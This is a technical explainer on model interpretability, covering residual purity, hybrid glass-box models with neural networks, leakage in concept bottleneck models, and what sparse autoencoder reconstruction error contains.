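Suppose someone reads only the constant and the curves of a model, so that the interactions are the residual r. Whether the curves can be trusted depends on whether r is pure, meaning that

E[r | Xᵢ = x] = 0 for every variable i in the readable part and every value x

An impure residual fails this condition because it still contains effects that belong to the curves, which makes the curves inaccurate. In the unpurified version of AND, an extreme case, both curves are flat. This suggests that neither input matters, although each adds half a point on average.

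When the residual is pure, the curves are correct but incomplete. No other curves could explain more of the function under the given distribution. In the purified version of AND with fair coins, the curve for x₁ rises by 0.5, which is the average change in output when x₁ goes from 0 to 1. The actual change is 1 when x₂ is 1 and 0 when x₂ is 0.

For some claims, the purity of a residual therefore matters more than its size. If the inputs are independent, the claim "on average, a higher x₁ raises the output by half a point" requires only that the residual be pure. The claim "a higher x₁ would raise the output for this applicant" also depends on how the residual changes with x₁ for that applicant. An impure residual undermines both claims. The same distinction applies when the residual is a neural network, although a network has no table of cells to purify.

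A residual that is pure for one population can be impure for another. With fair coins, the residual of AND is (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5). If each input is instead 1 with probability 0.9, the average of this residual over x₂ is 0.4(x₁ − 0.5), which is not zero. The curve for x₁ should then rise by 0.9 instead of 0.5. Someone who purifies a model on one hospital's patients and reads the curves at another can therefore be misled, even if the model has not changed.

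### Why a pure residual can still decide the output

A pure residual can be any size. XOR with fair coins has no main effects, so its correct curves are flat and the residual contains everything except the constant.

The size of the residual varies widely between trained models. With curves and pairs, TreeHFD left between 0.1% and 3% of the output's variance unexplained on Bénard's nine datasets, so the residual is often small for ordinary tables. Curves alone can leave much more unexplained. The poker model is the extreme case, where they explain almost nothing. Ferrere and colleagues found that curves explained only 36% of the variance for a network trained on results from the video game Dota 2, and 54% for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Using 10,000 basic functions, including interactions between nearby pixels, raised the figure for the digit network to 86%, but few people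 could read an explanation that long.

A residual that holds a small share of the variance can still matter, because variance is an average over inputs. When each input of AND is 1 with probability 0.9, the interaction holds only 5% of the variance. Yet at (0, 0), which occurs 1% of the time, the interaction equals 0.81. Without it, the constant and the curves give −0.81, while the true output is 0. If a model's output feeds a yes-or-no decision, the residual changes the decision whenever it moves the total across the threshold. In borderline cases, even a very small residual can do this.

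The size of the residual also depends on the scale of the output. Lengerich and colleagues point out that, for positive inputs, x₁x₂ contains an interaction but its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, does not. An analyst who explains predicted prices in dollars may find a large residual that would vanish if they explained the logarithm of the price.

Interactions also make it harder to prove anything about a prediction, even when each term is readable. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study sufficient explanations, which are sets of input variables that, when held fixed, guarantee the prediction however the other variables change within a stated range. For a neural additive model without interactions, the number of verification queries needed to find the smallest such set grows only linearly with the number of variables. (A verification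 query asks a program to prove a property of a network for a whole range of inputs.) Refaeli and colleagues prove that allowing interactions makes the problem as hard as for an unrestricted network, even if each interaction is limited to a fixed number of variables. Under standard assumptions, the number of queries is then exponential in the worst case.

The difficulty comes from variables that appear in more than one term. In an example from Refaeli and colleagues, two terms share x₂. The terms equal −2 and 3 when x₂ = 0, and 3 and −2 when x₂ = 1. Their sum is 1 either way, so x₂ cannot change a decision that depends only on whether the sum is positive. But checking the terms separately means adding the worst value of each, which cannot rule out a total of −4. Refaeli and colleagues use this check as a stricter standard that is easier to compute. Its guarantees are sound, but it can require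 more variables than necessary. Their other solution is to limit how much the interactions overlap.

### Products instead of sums

When a pure residual is large, an analyst can add more interaction terms or choose a readable form that is not a sum of effects. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* argues for the second option, citing three failures of additive explanations. SHAP, which gives each variable one score per prediction, can score a variable zero when its main effect and interactions cancel. Partial dependence plots, which show the average output at each value of one variable, leave out interactions. Additive explanations can also show false patterns where data are sparse. Purification does not fix the problem with partial dependence plots, because a correct curve can still be flat for a variable that matters a great deal.

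The paper illustrates this with independent variables and the function

y = x₁² · x₂ · (1 + x₃)

where x₃ has a mean of −1. The factor 1 + x₃ then averages zero, so the average output is zero at every value of x₁, even though x₁² multiplies everything else. With the distributions used in the example (and leaving out the added noise), the functional ANOVA shares are 10% for main effects, 44% for pairs and 46% for the three-way interaction. A glass-box model with every curve and every pair would therefore still leave nearly half of the variance in a pure residual. As a product of three one-variable factors, however, the function is short and easy to read.

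The paper's method, Tensor Separation Learning (TSL), fits a model in stages. Each stage is the difference between two products:

λ₊ · g₁(x₁) · g₂(x₂) · … − λ₋ · h₁(x₁) · h₂(x₂) · …

Each factor is a positive function of one variable. If the variables are independent, averaging a product over all of them except x₁ only multiplies g₁ by a constant, so a plot of the average shows the true shape of g₁. The constant cannot be zero because the factors are positive. If they could be negative, the constant for x₁² in the example above would be the mean of x₂ times the mean of 1 + x₃, which is zero, and x₁² would disappear from the plot. Positive factors allowed TSL to recover the quadratic effect of x₁, while the ordinary partial dependence plots of all the fitted models were nearly flat.

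On 27 regression datasets, TSL was the most accurate interpretable model on five and the Explainable Boosting Machine on another five. An older method that also uses products was the most accurate on 13. Each comparison rests on a single split of the data, so narrow wins mean little, but some gaps were wide. On a social mobility dataset whose structure is known to be multiplicative, TSL's typical error was 9.5, against 17.7 to 21.7 for the tree ensembles and the Explainable Boosting Machine. The paper acknowledges that the Explainable Boosting Machine remains the stronger choice when effects are mostly additive.

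The main drawback of using products is that their factors are not unique. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always either both negative or both positive. If we double the factor for x₁ and halve the factor for x₂ only on the negative side, no prediction on such data changes, but both curves change shape. In practice, TSL fitted the same stage to several random resamples of one dataset and got two distinct versions of the factors. A product may explain more of the function than a purified sum, which may leave much of it unexplained, but the sum's terms are unique under the conditions given earlier.

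Reading only part of a product model is risky too. On the California data, TSL's first stage learned high factors for the longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco and for the latitude of the Bay Area. Multiplying these factors gave high house prices in parts of the inland desert, which the second stage then subtracted. Anyone who treated the second stage as a minor correction would have concluded that houses in the desert were expensive, an error like the high prices that the unpurified trees gave for the ocean.

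## Can a glass-box model keep its meaning when a black box is added?

A neural network has no table of cells to purify, and it can capture any amount of an effect that the readable part is supposed to show. Whether the readable part keeps its meaning therefore depends on how the designer combines the two. The designer can add the network's output to the readable terms, let the network replace them on some inputs, or use it to supply extra information alongside a set of readable concepts.

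### A network added to readable terms

In semi-structured regression, a prediction is the sum of readable terms and the output of a neural network. The network can use inputs that do not fit into a formula. To predict the rent of an apartment, for example, the readable terms might be the number of guests and the review score, while the network reads the written description. Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2021), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, write a model with linear readable terms as

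η = Xw + Uγ

Each row of X holds the readable inputs of one observation, and w holds their coefficients. U holds the values in the network's last hidden layer, and γ holds their weights, so Uγ is the network's contribution.

The trouble starts when the network also sees the inputs in X. A flexible network can learn a straight line as easily as anything else. For one input x, a network contribution d(x) and any number m,

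wx + d(x) = (w + m)x + (d(x) − mx)

Both sides give the same predictions, so the data do not determine the coefficient.

*deepregression* (Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the software package of that name, shows how much a regression coefficient can change when a neural network is added to the model. The simulation drew 1,000 values of x from a standard normal distribution and generated outcomes as Y = 2x + noise. Linear regression alone estimated the coefficient of x as 2.010. Adding a network that also took x as an input lowered the estimate to 0.907, because the network absorbed more than half of the effect. A correction called orthogonalisation brought the estimate back to 2.002.

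The correction finds the straight line inside the network's contribution and moves it to the readable part. Let dᵢ be the network's contribution for observation i. The best-fitting line through the origin has the slope a that minimises Σ(dᵢ − a·xᵢ)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ xᵢ(dᵢ − a·xᵢ) = 0, so a = Σ xᵢdᵢ / Σ xᵢ²

The network keeps rᵢ = dᵢ − a·xᵢ, which has no linear trend in x, and the coefficient becomes w + a. In the example, a is about 1.1.

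With several readable inputs, a matrix does the same job. Define P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. For any vector d, Pd is the closest vector to d that a weighted sum of the columns of X can produce, and (I − P)d is what remains, at right angles to every column. Rügamer and colleagues build this step into the network by replacing U with (I − P)U throughout training. They prove that the linear part is then identifiable with respect to the network. The reason is short. Suppose two versions of the model give the same output:

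Xw + (I − P)d = Xw′ + (I − P)d′

Then X(w − w′) = (I − P)(d′ − d). The left side is a linear combination of the columns of X, and the right side is orthogonal to all of them, so both sides must be zero. Therefore Xw = Xw′, and w = w′ if no column of X is a linear combination of the others. The theorem shows only that the coefficients are unique, since many settings of the network's weights give the same function.

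### Projecting after training

Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, found several problems with projecting during training. Networks usually train on small batches. If a batch has fewer observations than X has columns, the columns can normally reproduce any vector of that length, so I − P is zero and the projection removes the network's contribution. With 50 readable columns and batches of 32, the network would learn nothing. The projection also makes each prediction depend on the other observations in its batch, although switching it off after training solves this. Training also takes more steps.

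Rügamer's alternative is to train the model without any constraint and project once at the end:

new w = w + (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀUγ

new network contribution = (I − P)Uγ

The first line adds to the coefficients exactly what the second line subtracts from the network, so the predictions stay the same. This is purification applied to a network, with a projection instead of row and column means. It can use the whole dataset at once, which avoids the problem with batches.

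Rügamer compared the two versions on six public datasets, with an additive model and a plain network as baselines. The table gives the average squared error for four of the datasets, using the larger version of each network (lower is better). On the other two, all methods performed about equally well.

| Method | Airfoil | Concrete | Diabetes | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model, no network | 119 | 7.1 | 140 | 3.0 |
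| Network only | 22 | 5.0 | 63 | 2.0 |
| Both, projected during training | 113 | 7.2 | 120 | 2.9 |
| Both, projected after training | 14 | 4.9 | 57 | 1.9 |

Projecting during training lost nearly all the benefit of adding the network. On the airfoil data, it in effect produced an additive model, with the network contributing almost nothing. Projecting after training kept the network's accuracy and still made the readable terms identifiable.

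Skipping the projection is much worse for the coefficients. In simulations with true coefficients between −2.5 and 2.5, the typical error of an unconstrained model in most settings exceeded 1.5, the average size of the coefficients themselves. The damage varies on real data. Rügamer fitted a model to records of US flights from 1987 to 2008, and most curves hardly moved after the projection. But the effects of scheduled departure and arrival times on delays grew, because the network had captured part of them, and it was impossible to tell from the unprojected curves that these were the wrong ones.

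When X has more columns than the whole dataset has observations, the projection assigns everything to the readable part. The predictions don't change, but the coefficients are no longer unique, because many settings of w give the same output.

### Uncorrelated is weaker than pure

A projection removes from the network only what the readable terms can express. If those terms are straight lines, the network can keep a curve in the same input. Suppose the model has learned x³ and x is standard normal. The projection gives x a coefficient of E[x⁴]/E[x²] = 3 and leaves x³ − 3x in the network. That remainder is uncorrelated with x, but it depends on x alone and accounts for 40% of the output's variance, so it is an impure residual in the sense of the previous section. The coefficient of 3 is correct as the slope of the best straight line, although the function is flat at x = 0. It also depends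 on the data, and would be 0.6 if x were spread evenly between −1 and 1.

Replacing the lines with flexible curves fixes most of this. The usual choice is splines, which are smooth curves built from short polynomial pieces. Analysts normally add a penalty to keep splines from becoming too jagged. Rügamer points out that the plain projection ignores this penalty and so takes too much out of the network. Including the penalty in the projection corrects this and makes the curves smoother, but the network's remainder is then no longer exactly uncorrelated with them.

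### A black box behind a gate

Instead of adding two outputs, a gated model uses only one of them for each input. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, define it by a simple model h_s, a complex model h_c and a region Ω of the input space:

f(x) = h_s(x) if x lies in Ω, and h_c(x) otherwise

Transparency is the probability that an input falls in Ω, estimated as the share of the data that the simple model handles. It ranges from 0 for a black box to 1 for a fully readable model. The residual is zero inside Ω, and outside it the black box supplies the entire prediction.

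*Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) builds the gate in two ways. One uses if-then rules and sends any input that meets no rule to the black box. The other computes a weighted sum of the inputs, predicts "yes" above an upper threshold and "no" below a lower one, and sends the cases in between to the black box. Both versions start with a black box and replace it with the readable part where a simple model does almost as well.

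Their example from US census data predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Two rules handle 71.6% of the test cases, and both predict a lower income:

- The person has no capital gains or losses, at most 13 years of education and no bachelor's degree, and does not work in technical support.
- The person is 41 or younger, has no capital gains, works fewer than 40 hours a week and is not married to a civilian spouse.

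The hybrid's accuracy is 85.0%, against 85.6% for the black box alone. In a second example, which predicts juvenile delinquency from survey answers, two rules handle 80.0% of the cases, and the hybrid's accuracy is 90.6%, against 90.4% for the black box. These are favourable cases, but on data about shopping coupons and police stops, accuracy fell steadily as transparency rose.

Transparency can differ greatly between predicted classes, which the overall figure does not show. Both census rules predict a low income, so the black box makes every high-income prediction, and transparency is zero for people who receive one.

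### What the gate guarantees

Inside Ω, the rule is the complete reason for the prediction. It is a sufficient explanation, which Refaeli and colleagues have to search for with verification queries, and here no search is needed. Outside Ω, a reader knows only that the input met none of the rules, because the design places no limit on what the black box does there. The guarantee also applies only to the combined system. Where the rules overrule the black box, they don't describe how the black box itself behaves.

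Gated models are not unique either. Ferry and colleagues draw four hybrids that make identical predictions but have different regions Ω, because either the simple or the complex model can handle any input on which they agree. This non-uniqueness does less harm than it does in an additive model, where moving a linear term into the network changes what the coefficient appears to show. In a gated model, a rule such as "everyone who meets these conditions gets the prediction 'low income'" remains true of the model whichever part computes the answer, and only the transparency figure changes.

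That figure can be unstable. Ferry and colleagues retrained a rule-based hybrid many times and found that runs with identical settings could differ widely in transparency. On census income data, a small change in the setting that rewards transparency raised transparency from 0 to 0.5. With a later method that returns several models per run, a user who wanted transparency of at least 0.5 on the COMPAS records had to accept about 0.75 in half of the runs, possibly with lower accuracy.

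HybridCORELS searches for the best list of rules that covers at least a chosen share of the data. This guarantees a minimum level of transparency on the training set, but not in a different population, where more people may fall outside the rules.

### A side channel beside the concepts

A concept bottleneck model is readable in a different way, because users read concepts that a network has to recognise in the input. To classify a photograph of a bird, the model first estimates whether the bird has black wings, a hooked beak and so on. A second component then predicts the species from those estimates alone. Users can check the estimates and correct any that are wrong.

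This works well only if the concepts contain everything the task needs. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the requirement as

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Once the concepts C are known, the input X should give almost no further information about the label Y. Real concept sets often don't meet this condition, because labelling is expensive and nobody can list every useful concept in advance. Many designers therefore add a side channel, a set of unlabelled numbers that the network computes from the input and passes to the final predictor along with the concepts.

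Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured what this gains on two image collections, CUB (200 bird species) and AwA2 (50 kinds of animal). They also made an incomplete version of each, with most of the concepts removed. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly before any user corrections.

| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
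|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only, each rounded to yes or no | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Concepts and a side channel | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Black box | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |

The side channel makes little difference when the concepts are complete and adds more than 20 points of accuracy when they are not. On AwA2 with nine concepts, the model with a side channel is 15 points more accurate than a linear classifier given the true value of every concept, so a large part of its accuracy must come through the side channel.

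### How leakage differs from a side channel

Information can also get around the concepts without a separate channel. Suppose the estimate for "black wings" is 0.93 for one bird and 0.97 for another. A user reads both as "yes", but the final predictor receives the exact numbers, and training can make the difference between them encode the species. Leakage means that a concept's value carries more than the concept. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds. Writing Ĉᵢ for the model's value of concept i and Cᵢ for its true label, the definitions are

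leakage about the task: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

leakage about another concept j: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

They illustrate both with the function OR. Their models had to learn two yes-or-no concepts and predict whether at least one was present. When training put little weight on getting the concepts right, the values for the first concept resembled the task's answer more than the concept itself. This kind of leakage cannot occur in a hard bottleneck, which learns its concepts separately from the task and rounds each one to 0 or 1 before passing it on.

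Espinosa Zarlenga counts side channels as a form of leakage because both let task information bypass the concept labels. However, a side channel doesn't change what the concept values mean, and one can switch it off to see what changes. Leakage within the concept values alters their meaning and has no separate part to switch off.

In some designs, leakage and side channels are hard to tell apart. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a long vector, which can hold much more than a yes or no. Parisini and colleagues treat the extra content as leakage, whereas *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) treats the vectors as a side channel.

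### How far predictions rely on the side channel

Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which two predictions agree. The first prediction comes from the normal model. For the second, they replace the side channel's values for that input with the distribution of those values over the whole training set, so the input can affect the prediction only through the concepts.

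They tested five designs on CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of faces, and on MNIST-Addition, where the task is to add two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on MNIST-Addition, where the digits are the concepts and fully determine the sum. This was true even of designs whose final predictor could have computed the sum without the side channel. Reliance on a side channel therefore doesn't prove that the concepts were insufficient, because training only for accuracy doesn't penalize using the channel.

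Sometimes a model needs the side channel because its final predictor is too simple. If the label is the XOR of two concepts, a linear predictor cannot compute it from the concepts, however accurate they are. The side channel can supply the missing combinations, such as "the first concept but not the second". In functional ANOVA terms, it then carries the interaction between the concepts. On MNIST-Addition, designs with linear predictors were accurate only when they depended wholly on the side channel, and those independent of it were very inaccurate.

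Debot and Marra also penalized any difference between the two predictions during training. For a linear model that judges whether a face is young, accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. With the penalty, the largest weights moved from unlabelled side-channel values to concepts such as grey hair. In this case, the model had been relying heavily on the side channel for a gain of about 0.2 percentage points.

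If 90% of inputs belong to one class, a model can score highly by predicting that class in both modes. The score also counts only changes in the final label, not changes in confidence. The paper understates sampling error. For a score of 60% on 1,000 inputs, it gives a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but its formula yields about 56% to 64%.

### What happens when users correct concepts

If a model uses its concepts, correcting them should improve its predictions. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) adds the reverse test, in which deliberately wrong values should worsen the predictions. A model that bypasses its concepts should respond weakly to both. On CUB, an ordinary concept bottleneck improved more when given true concept values than a concept embedding model did. LDCBM, a design that aims to leave fewer routes around the concepts, improved almost as much as the ordinary bottleneck. The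 paper rightly describes the tests as measuring responsiveness to concepts and not leakage directly.

Marcou and colleagues varied the size of the side channel on CUB with 22 concepts. With 20 side-channel values, final-prediction accuracy rose as they corrected more concepts, but with 500 values and no special training, it barely changed. The concept predictions were about equally accurate in both models, so high concept accuracy does not show that the final prediction uses the concepts.

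Marcou and colleagues restored the response by adding a training penalty for errors that the model makes when every concept has its true value. With this penalty, the models responded strongly at both sizes, and correcting every concept raised accuracy from 68% to above 90%. A linear classifier reaches only 84.9% with the true concepts, so the model was combining the corrections with information from the side channel.

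Their model also updates the side channel when a user corrects a concept. It treats the concepts and the side-channel values as jointly normal variables. For one concept and one side-channel value, the update is

new side-channel mean = old mean + (covariance / concept variance) × change in the concept

If the covariance between the concept and the side channel is 0.6 and the concept's variance is 1, raising the concept by 2 raises the side-channel mean by 1.2. This may make corrections more useful, but it complicates a causal claim, because the change in the prediction reflects both the concept and everything the model has learned to associate with it.

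### Is leakage always harmful?

Parisini and colleagues argue that leakage defeats the purpose of a concept bottleneck, which they call interpretable when its output can be traced entirely to the values of meaningful concepts. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the value for tumour grade. A clinician who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread as well. Parisini and colleagues also report that their leakage scores predict well how models respond to corrections.

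Espinosa Zarlenga replies that some leakage is benign, and that banning it makes models useless wherever the concept set is incomplete. Researchers have no agreed definition of interpretability, so the paper relies mainly on three measures: how accurate the predictions are, how accurate the concepts are, and whether correcting concepts helps. A leaky model can do well on all three if its training penalises the errors that remain when every concept is corrected. Results from Marcou and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, support this.

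The paper also argues, less convincingly, that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. But a hard bottleneck computes each prediction only from its concept values, so those values fully explain the prediction even when they don't fully explain the true label. Leakage is a different problem because the explanation no longer matches what the model computes.

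The paper's defence of benign leakage also rests on two conditions. Sufficiency requires the extra information to include whatever the concepts lack about the task. Localisation requires the information about each concept to sit in that concept's own value. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga also co-authored, proves that these conditions do not make corrections safe. For any chosen amount, there is a case in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, and correcting the concepts increases the expected error by more than that amount.

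For example, suppose the label is the concept itself, which is present half the time, and the model gets the concept wrong on a random 10% of inputs. Its side channel is 1 on exactly those inputs and 0 elsewhere, and the final predictor reverses the concept whenever the side channel is 1. The side channel therefore compensates for every error, and the predictions are always right. If a user then corrects the concept on the 10% where it is wrong, the side channel is still 1 on those inputs, so the predictor reverses the correct values and accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. Both conditions hold exactly in this example.

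Training with every concept corrected would discourage this particular arrangement, but users seldom correct every concept. Verghese and colleagues found that such training does not reliably prevent harm from partial corrections. Suppose the label is "yes" when two concepts are equal, and the model has both concepts wrong. The prediction is right, but correcting one concept makes it wrong until the other is corrected too. This can happen without leakage, so a harmful correction is not by itself evidence of leakage. They further penalize any correction that increases the error along the way, and report that this substantially reduces the harm without lowering accuracy.

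The dispute is therefore partly about which claim the concepts must support. Benign leakage may be acceptable to someone who wants accurate predictions that improve with human corrections. But no one can then claim that a prediction followed from the listed concepts, because a model can respond well to corrections and still take much of its information from elsewhere.

### Which readings remain valid

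| Design | A valid reading | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | "The best linear summary of the model has this coefficient for x" | The designer has projected the network, and the reader names the data |
| Gated | "Every input that meets this rule gets this prediction" | None, if one reads the rules in order |
| Concepts with a side channel | "Changing this concept changes this prediction" | Someone has tested the change in the full model |
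| Hard concept bottleneck | "This prediction follows from these concept values" | There is no side channel |

Even a projected coefficient can misstate the effect of changing one input alone. Suppose the model has learned x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The readable part uses only x₁, while the network receives both. The projection gives x₁ a coefficient of 1.8, because the best linear prediction of x₂ from x₁ is 0.8x₁. But raising x₁ by one unit with x₂ fixed raises the output by only 1, since the network's remainder, x₂ − 0.8x₁, falls by 0.8. Adding x₂ to the readable part would give both inputs their correct coefficient of 1. Identifiability makes the coefficients unique, but they may still include the effects of correlated inputs that only the network receives.

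A rule in a gated model supports firmer claims about individuals. If someone who meets the first census rule moves from sales to a clerical job, the prediction cannot change, because the rule still applies. But the rule does not show that a bachelor's degree would raise that person's predicted income. With a degree, the person no longer meets the first rule, and the black box decides unless the second rule applies.

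Concept readings need the most care. High concept accuracy supports the claim that the model detected black wings, but not the claim that it chose the species because of them. Supporting the second claim for a particular bird requires changing the concept value while holding the side channel fixed, then checking whether the predicted species changes. If the concept value also leaks, meaning it carries information about more than the wings, that extra information may contribute to any change in the prediction.

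## What is in the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder?

If the reconstruction error e = x − x̂ held only concepts that the SAE was too small to learn, a large enough dictionary would remove it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured how far size helps. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4's residual stream, the largest with 16 million features. For an SAE with n features in its dictionary and k active at a time, they fitted the formula

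L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is a normalised squared error, comparable to FVU. With 32 active features, the formula simplifies to

L(n, 32) ≈ 1.49 · n^(−0.163) + 0.20

Going from 131,000 to 16.8 million features lowers the first term from 0.22 to 0.10, and halving it again would take about 70 times as many features. The second term does not depend on n, so according to the formula, even an unlimited dictionary would leave 20% of the variance unexplained. Quadrupling the number of active features to 128 lowers this only to 18%.

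The floor is an extrapolation, and no SAE has reached it. Gao and colleagues had no prior reason to expect a floor, but added one because it made the formula fit much better. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, which an SAE learns extremely slowly. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the test of this idea. On pure Gaussian noise, the error fell with dictionary size at an exponent of only 0.04, against about 0.26 for GPT-2 activations. Halving the error would then take about 33 million times as many features for the noise and 14 times as many for GPT-2. An error term that shrinks as slowly as it did for the noise looks constant at any dictionary size anyone can train.

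### Predicting the error from the activation

The floor prompted Engels and colleagues to study the error itself. They used 329 publicly released SAEs for Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on the other 97,000.

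One regression fits a vector a so that a · x is close to ‖e‖², the squared length of the error. The other fits a matrix B so that Bx is close to e, the whole error vector. For both, R² is the share of the variance that the regression explains on the test data.

Engels and colleagues report that the activation predicts the size of the error with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. Their layer-by-layer results fall below that range in some layers, with low values in the first few and a steep drop in the last few. In the layers between, the activation predicts the size of the error much better than the token's identity, the number of active features, the length of the activation or the language model's loss does.

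The R² for the error vector varies more, from 0.15 to 0.72. SAE reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but this alone doesn't explain why the error is predictable. If it did, the error would be a fraction of x, and the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual similarity is about 0.5.

### Linear and nonlinear error

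The second regression splits the error in two:

linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = e − Bx

Engels and colleagues then calculate a nonlinear FVU, the share of the activation's variance that remains unexplained after adding Bx to the reconstruction. It is roughly the ordinary FVU multiplied by 1 − R². Suppose one SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and an R² of 0.50, and a wider one has an FVU of 0.20 and an R² of 0.25. The nonlinear FVU is 0.15 for both, so the wider SAE reduces only the linear error.

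The measurements in the middle layers follow this pattern:

| Quantity | Wider dictionary | More active features |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the size of the error | Falls | Mostly rises |
| R² for the error vector | Falls | Falls |
| Nonlinear FVU | Roughly constant | Falls |

The nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant across dictionaries whose sizes varied more than tenfold. In the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined in detail, it fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, although they had fewer SAEs to compare there. The curve they fitted to the total error levels off above the nonlinear FVU. If both trends continue, even a very wide SAE will leave some linear error.

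The pattern also holds for individual tokens. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by one constant gave a good prediction of a larger SAE's error on the same token. The larger SAE therefore has large errors on mostly the same tokens, and researchers can estimate where it will fail before training it. As the dictionary grows, the linear error on a given token shrinks and the nonlinear error barely changes.

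### A model of the error

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues assume that the language model builds an activation from M concept directions yᵢ, each with a strength wᵢ that is usually zero, plus a dense part that no small set of directions can represent:

x = Σ wᵢyᵢ + dense(x), with i from 1 to M

The SAE learns only the m most common directions, and learns them imperfectly, so its reconstruction is x̂ = Σ ŵᵢŷᵢ, with i from 1 to m. Subtracting gives

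e = Σ wᵢyᵢ (i > m) + dense(x) + introduced(x)

introduced(x) = Σ (wᵢyᵢ − ŵᵢŷᵢ), with i from 1 to m

The first term contains the concepts that the SAE has not learned, which the paper calls absent features. The last term is the SAE's own inaccuracy. If a concept has strength 5 and the SAE assigns it 4.5, for example, the missing 0.5 is introduced error. (The paper defines the introduced part with the opposite sign but still adds it, which contradicts e = x − x̂. The slip does not affect the size of any term.)

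In this model, the linear error consists mostly of unlearned concepts and the dense part, while the nonlinear error consists mostly of what the SAE introduces. A wider dictionary leaves fewer concepts unlearned, so the linear error shrinks. The argument assumes that no linear map can predict the error the SAE introduces, which is not entirely right because a linear map can perfectly predict the error from uniform shrinkage.

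Testing the model requires activations whose composition is known. Engels and colleagues took reconstructions from an SAE with about 16,000 features and treated them as artificial activations, since each is a sum of known directions. They passed these through the same SAE after deleting some of its features, to imitate unlearned concepts. They also added Gaussian noise to the artificial activations, to imitate the dense part, and to the SAE's output, to imitate introduced error. The estimates tracked the amounts of noise closely, as these correlations show:

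| Noise added to | Estimated dense part | Estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| The artificial activation | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| The SAE's output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A second test by Engels and colleagues failed. This time each artificial activation was a sum of about 100 directions, drawn from 100,000 random ones in a 4,000-dimensional space. Instead of running an SAE, they simulated the reconstruction by leaving some directions out of the sum. Without any noise, the nonlinear error should have been zero however many directions were left out, but it was largest when they left out an intermediate number, and the explained variance traced a parabola. They suggest that random vectors lack the structure of real SAE features.

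### What linear predictability can show

A high R² for the error vector need not mean that the SAE has missed concepts it could still learn, because some methods produce a high R² on any data. Principal component analysis, for example, keeps the directions with the most variance and discards the rest. Its error is a fixed linear function of x, so R² is exactly 1 even for pure noise. An SAE that neglects whole directions behaves the same way. In that case, the regression shows which directions the SAE neglects, but not whether they contain sparse concepts or dense noise.

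The reconstruction error may contain directions that the SAE has already learned. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses an activation with one stable component and a random component spread over many other directions, all of them in the dictionary. Suppose the stable component has strength 1 and the random one has a typical strength of 0.1 along each of 100 directions. An SAE that drops strengths below 0.5 almost always keeps only the stable component. It loses about half of the squared length, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. A linear map predicts this error almost perfectly, even though every direction involved is in the dictionary. A wider dictionary would not reduce the error, because the cause is the rule that keeps few features active.

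The nonlinear error also has a simpler meaning than its name suggests. Let A be the matrix that best predicts the reconstruction x̂ from x. Since e = x − x̂, the best linear prediction of e is x − Ax, and therefore

nonlinear error = (x − x̂) − (x − Ax) = Ax − x̂

The nonlinear error is thus the part of the SAE's output that is not linear in x, with the sign reversed. A nonlinear FVU that stays constant as the dictionary grows means SAEs of different widths depart from a linear map by about the same amount. It does not show that the language model contains anything nonlinear. For example, suppose an activation consists of a single concept whose strength is 0, 1, 2 or 3, each equally often, and the SAE sets strengths below 2 to zero. The error is 1 when the strength is 1, and zero otherwise. A linear function of the activation predicts only 7% of the variance of this error, so 93% of it counts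 as nonlinear, even though the activation contains only one linear concept.

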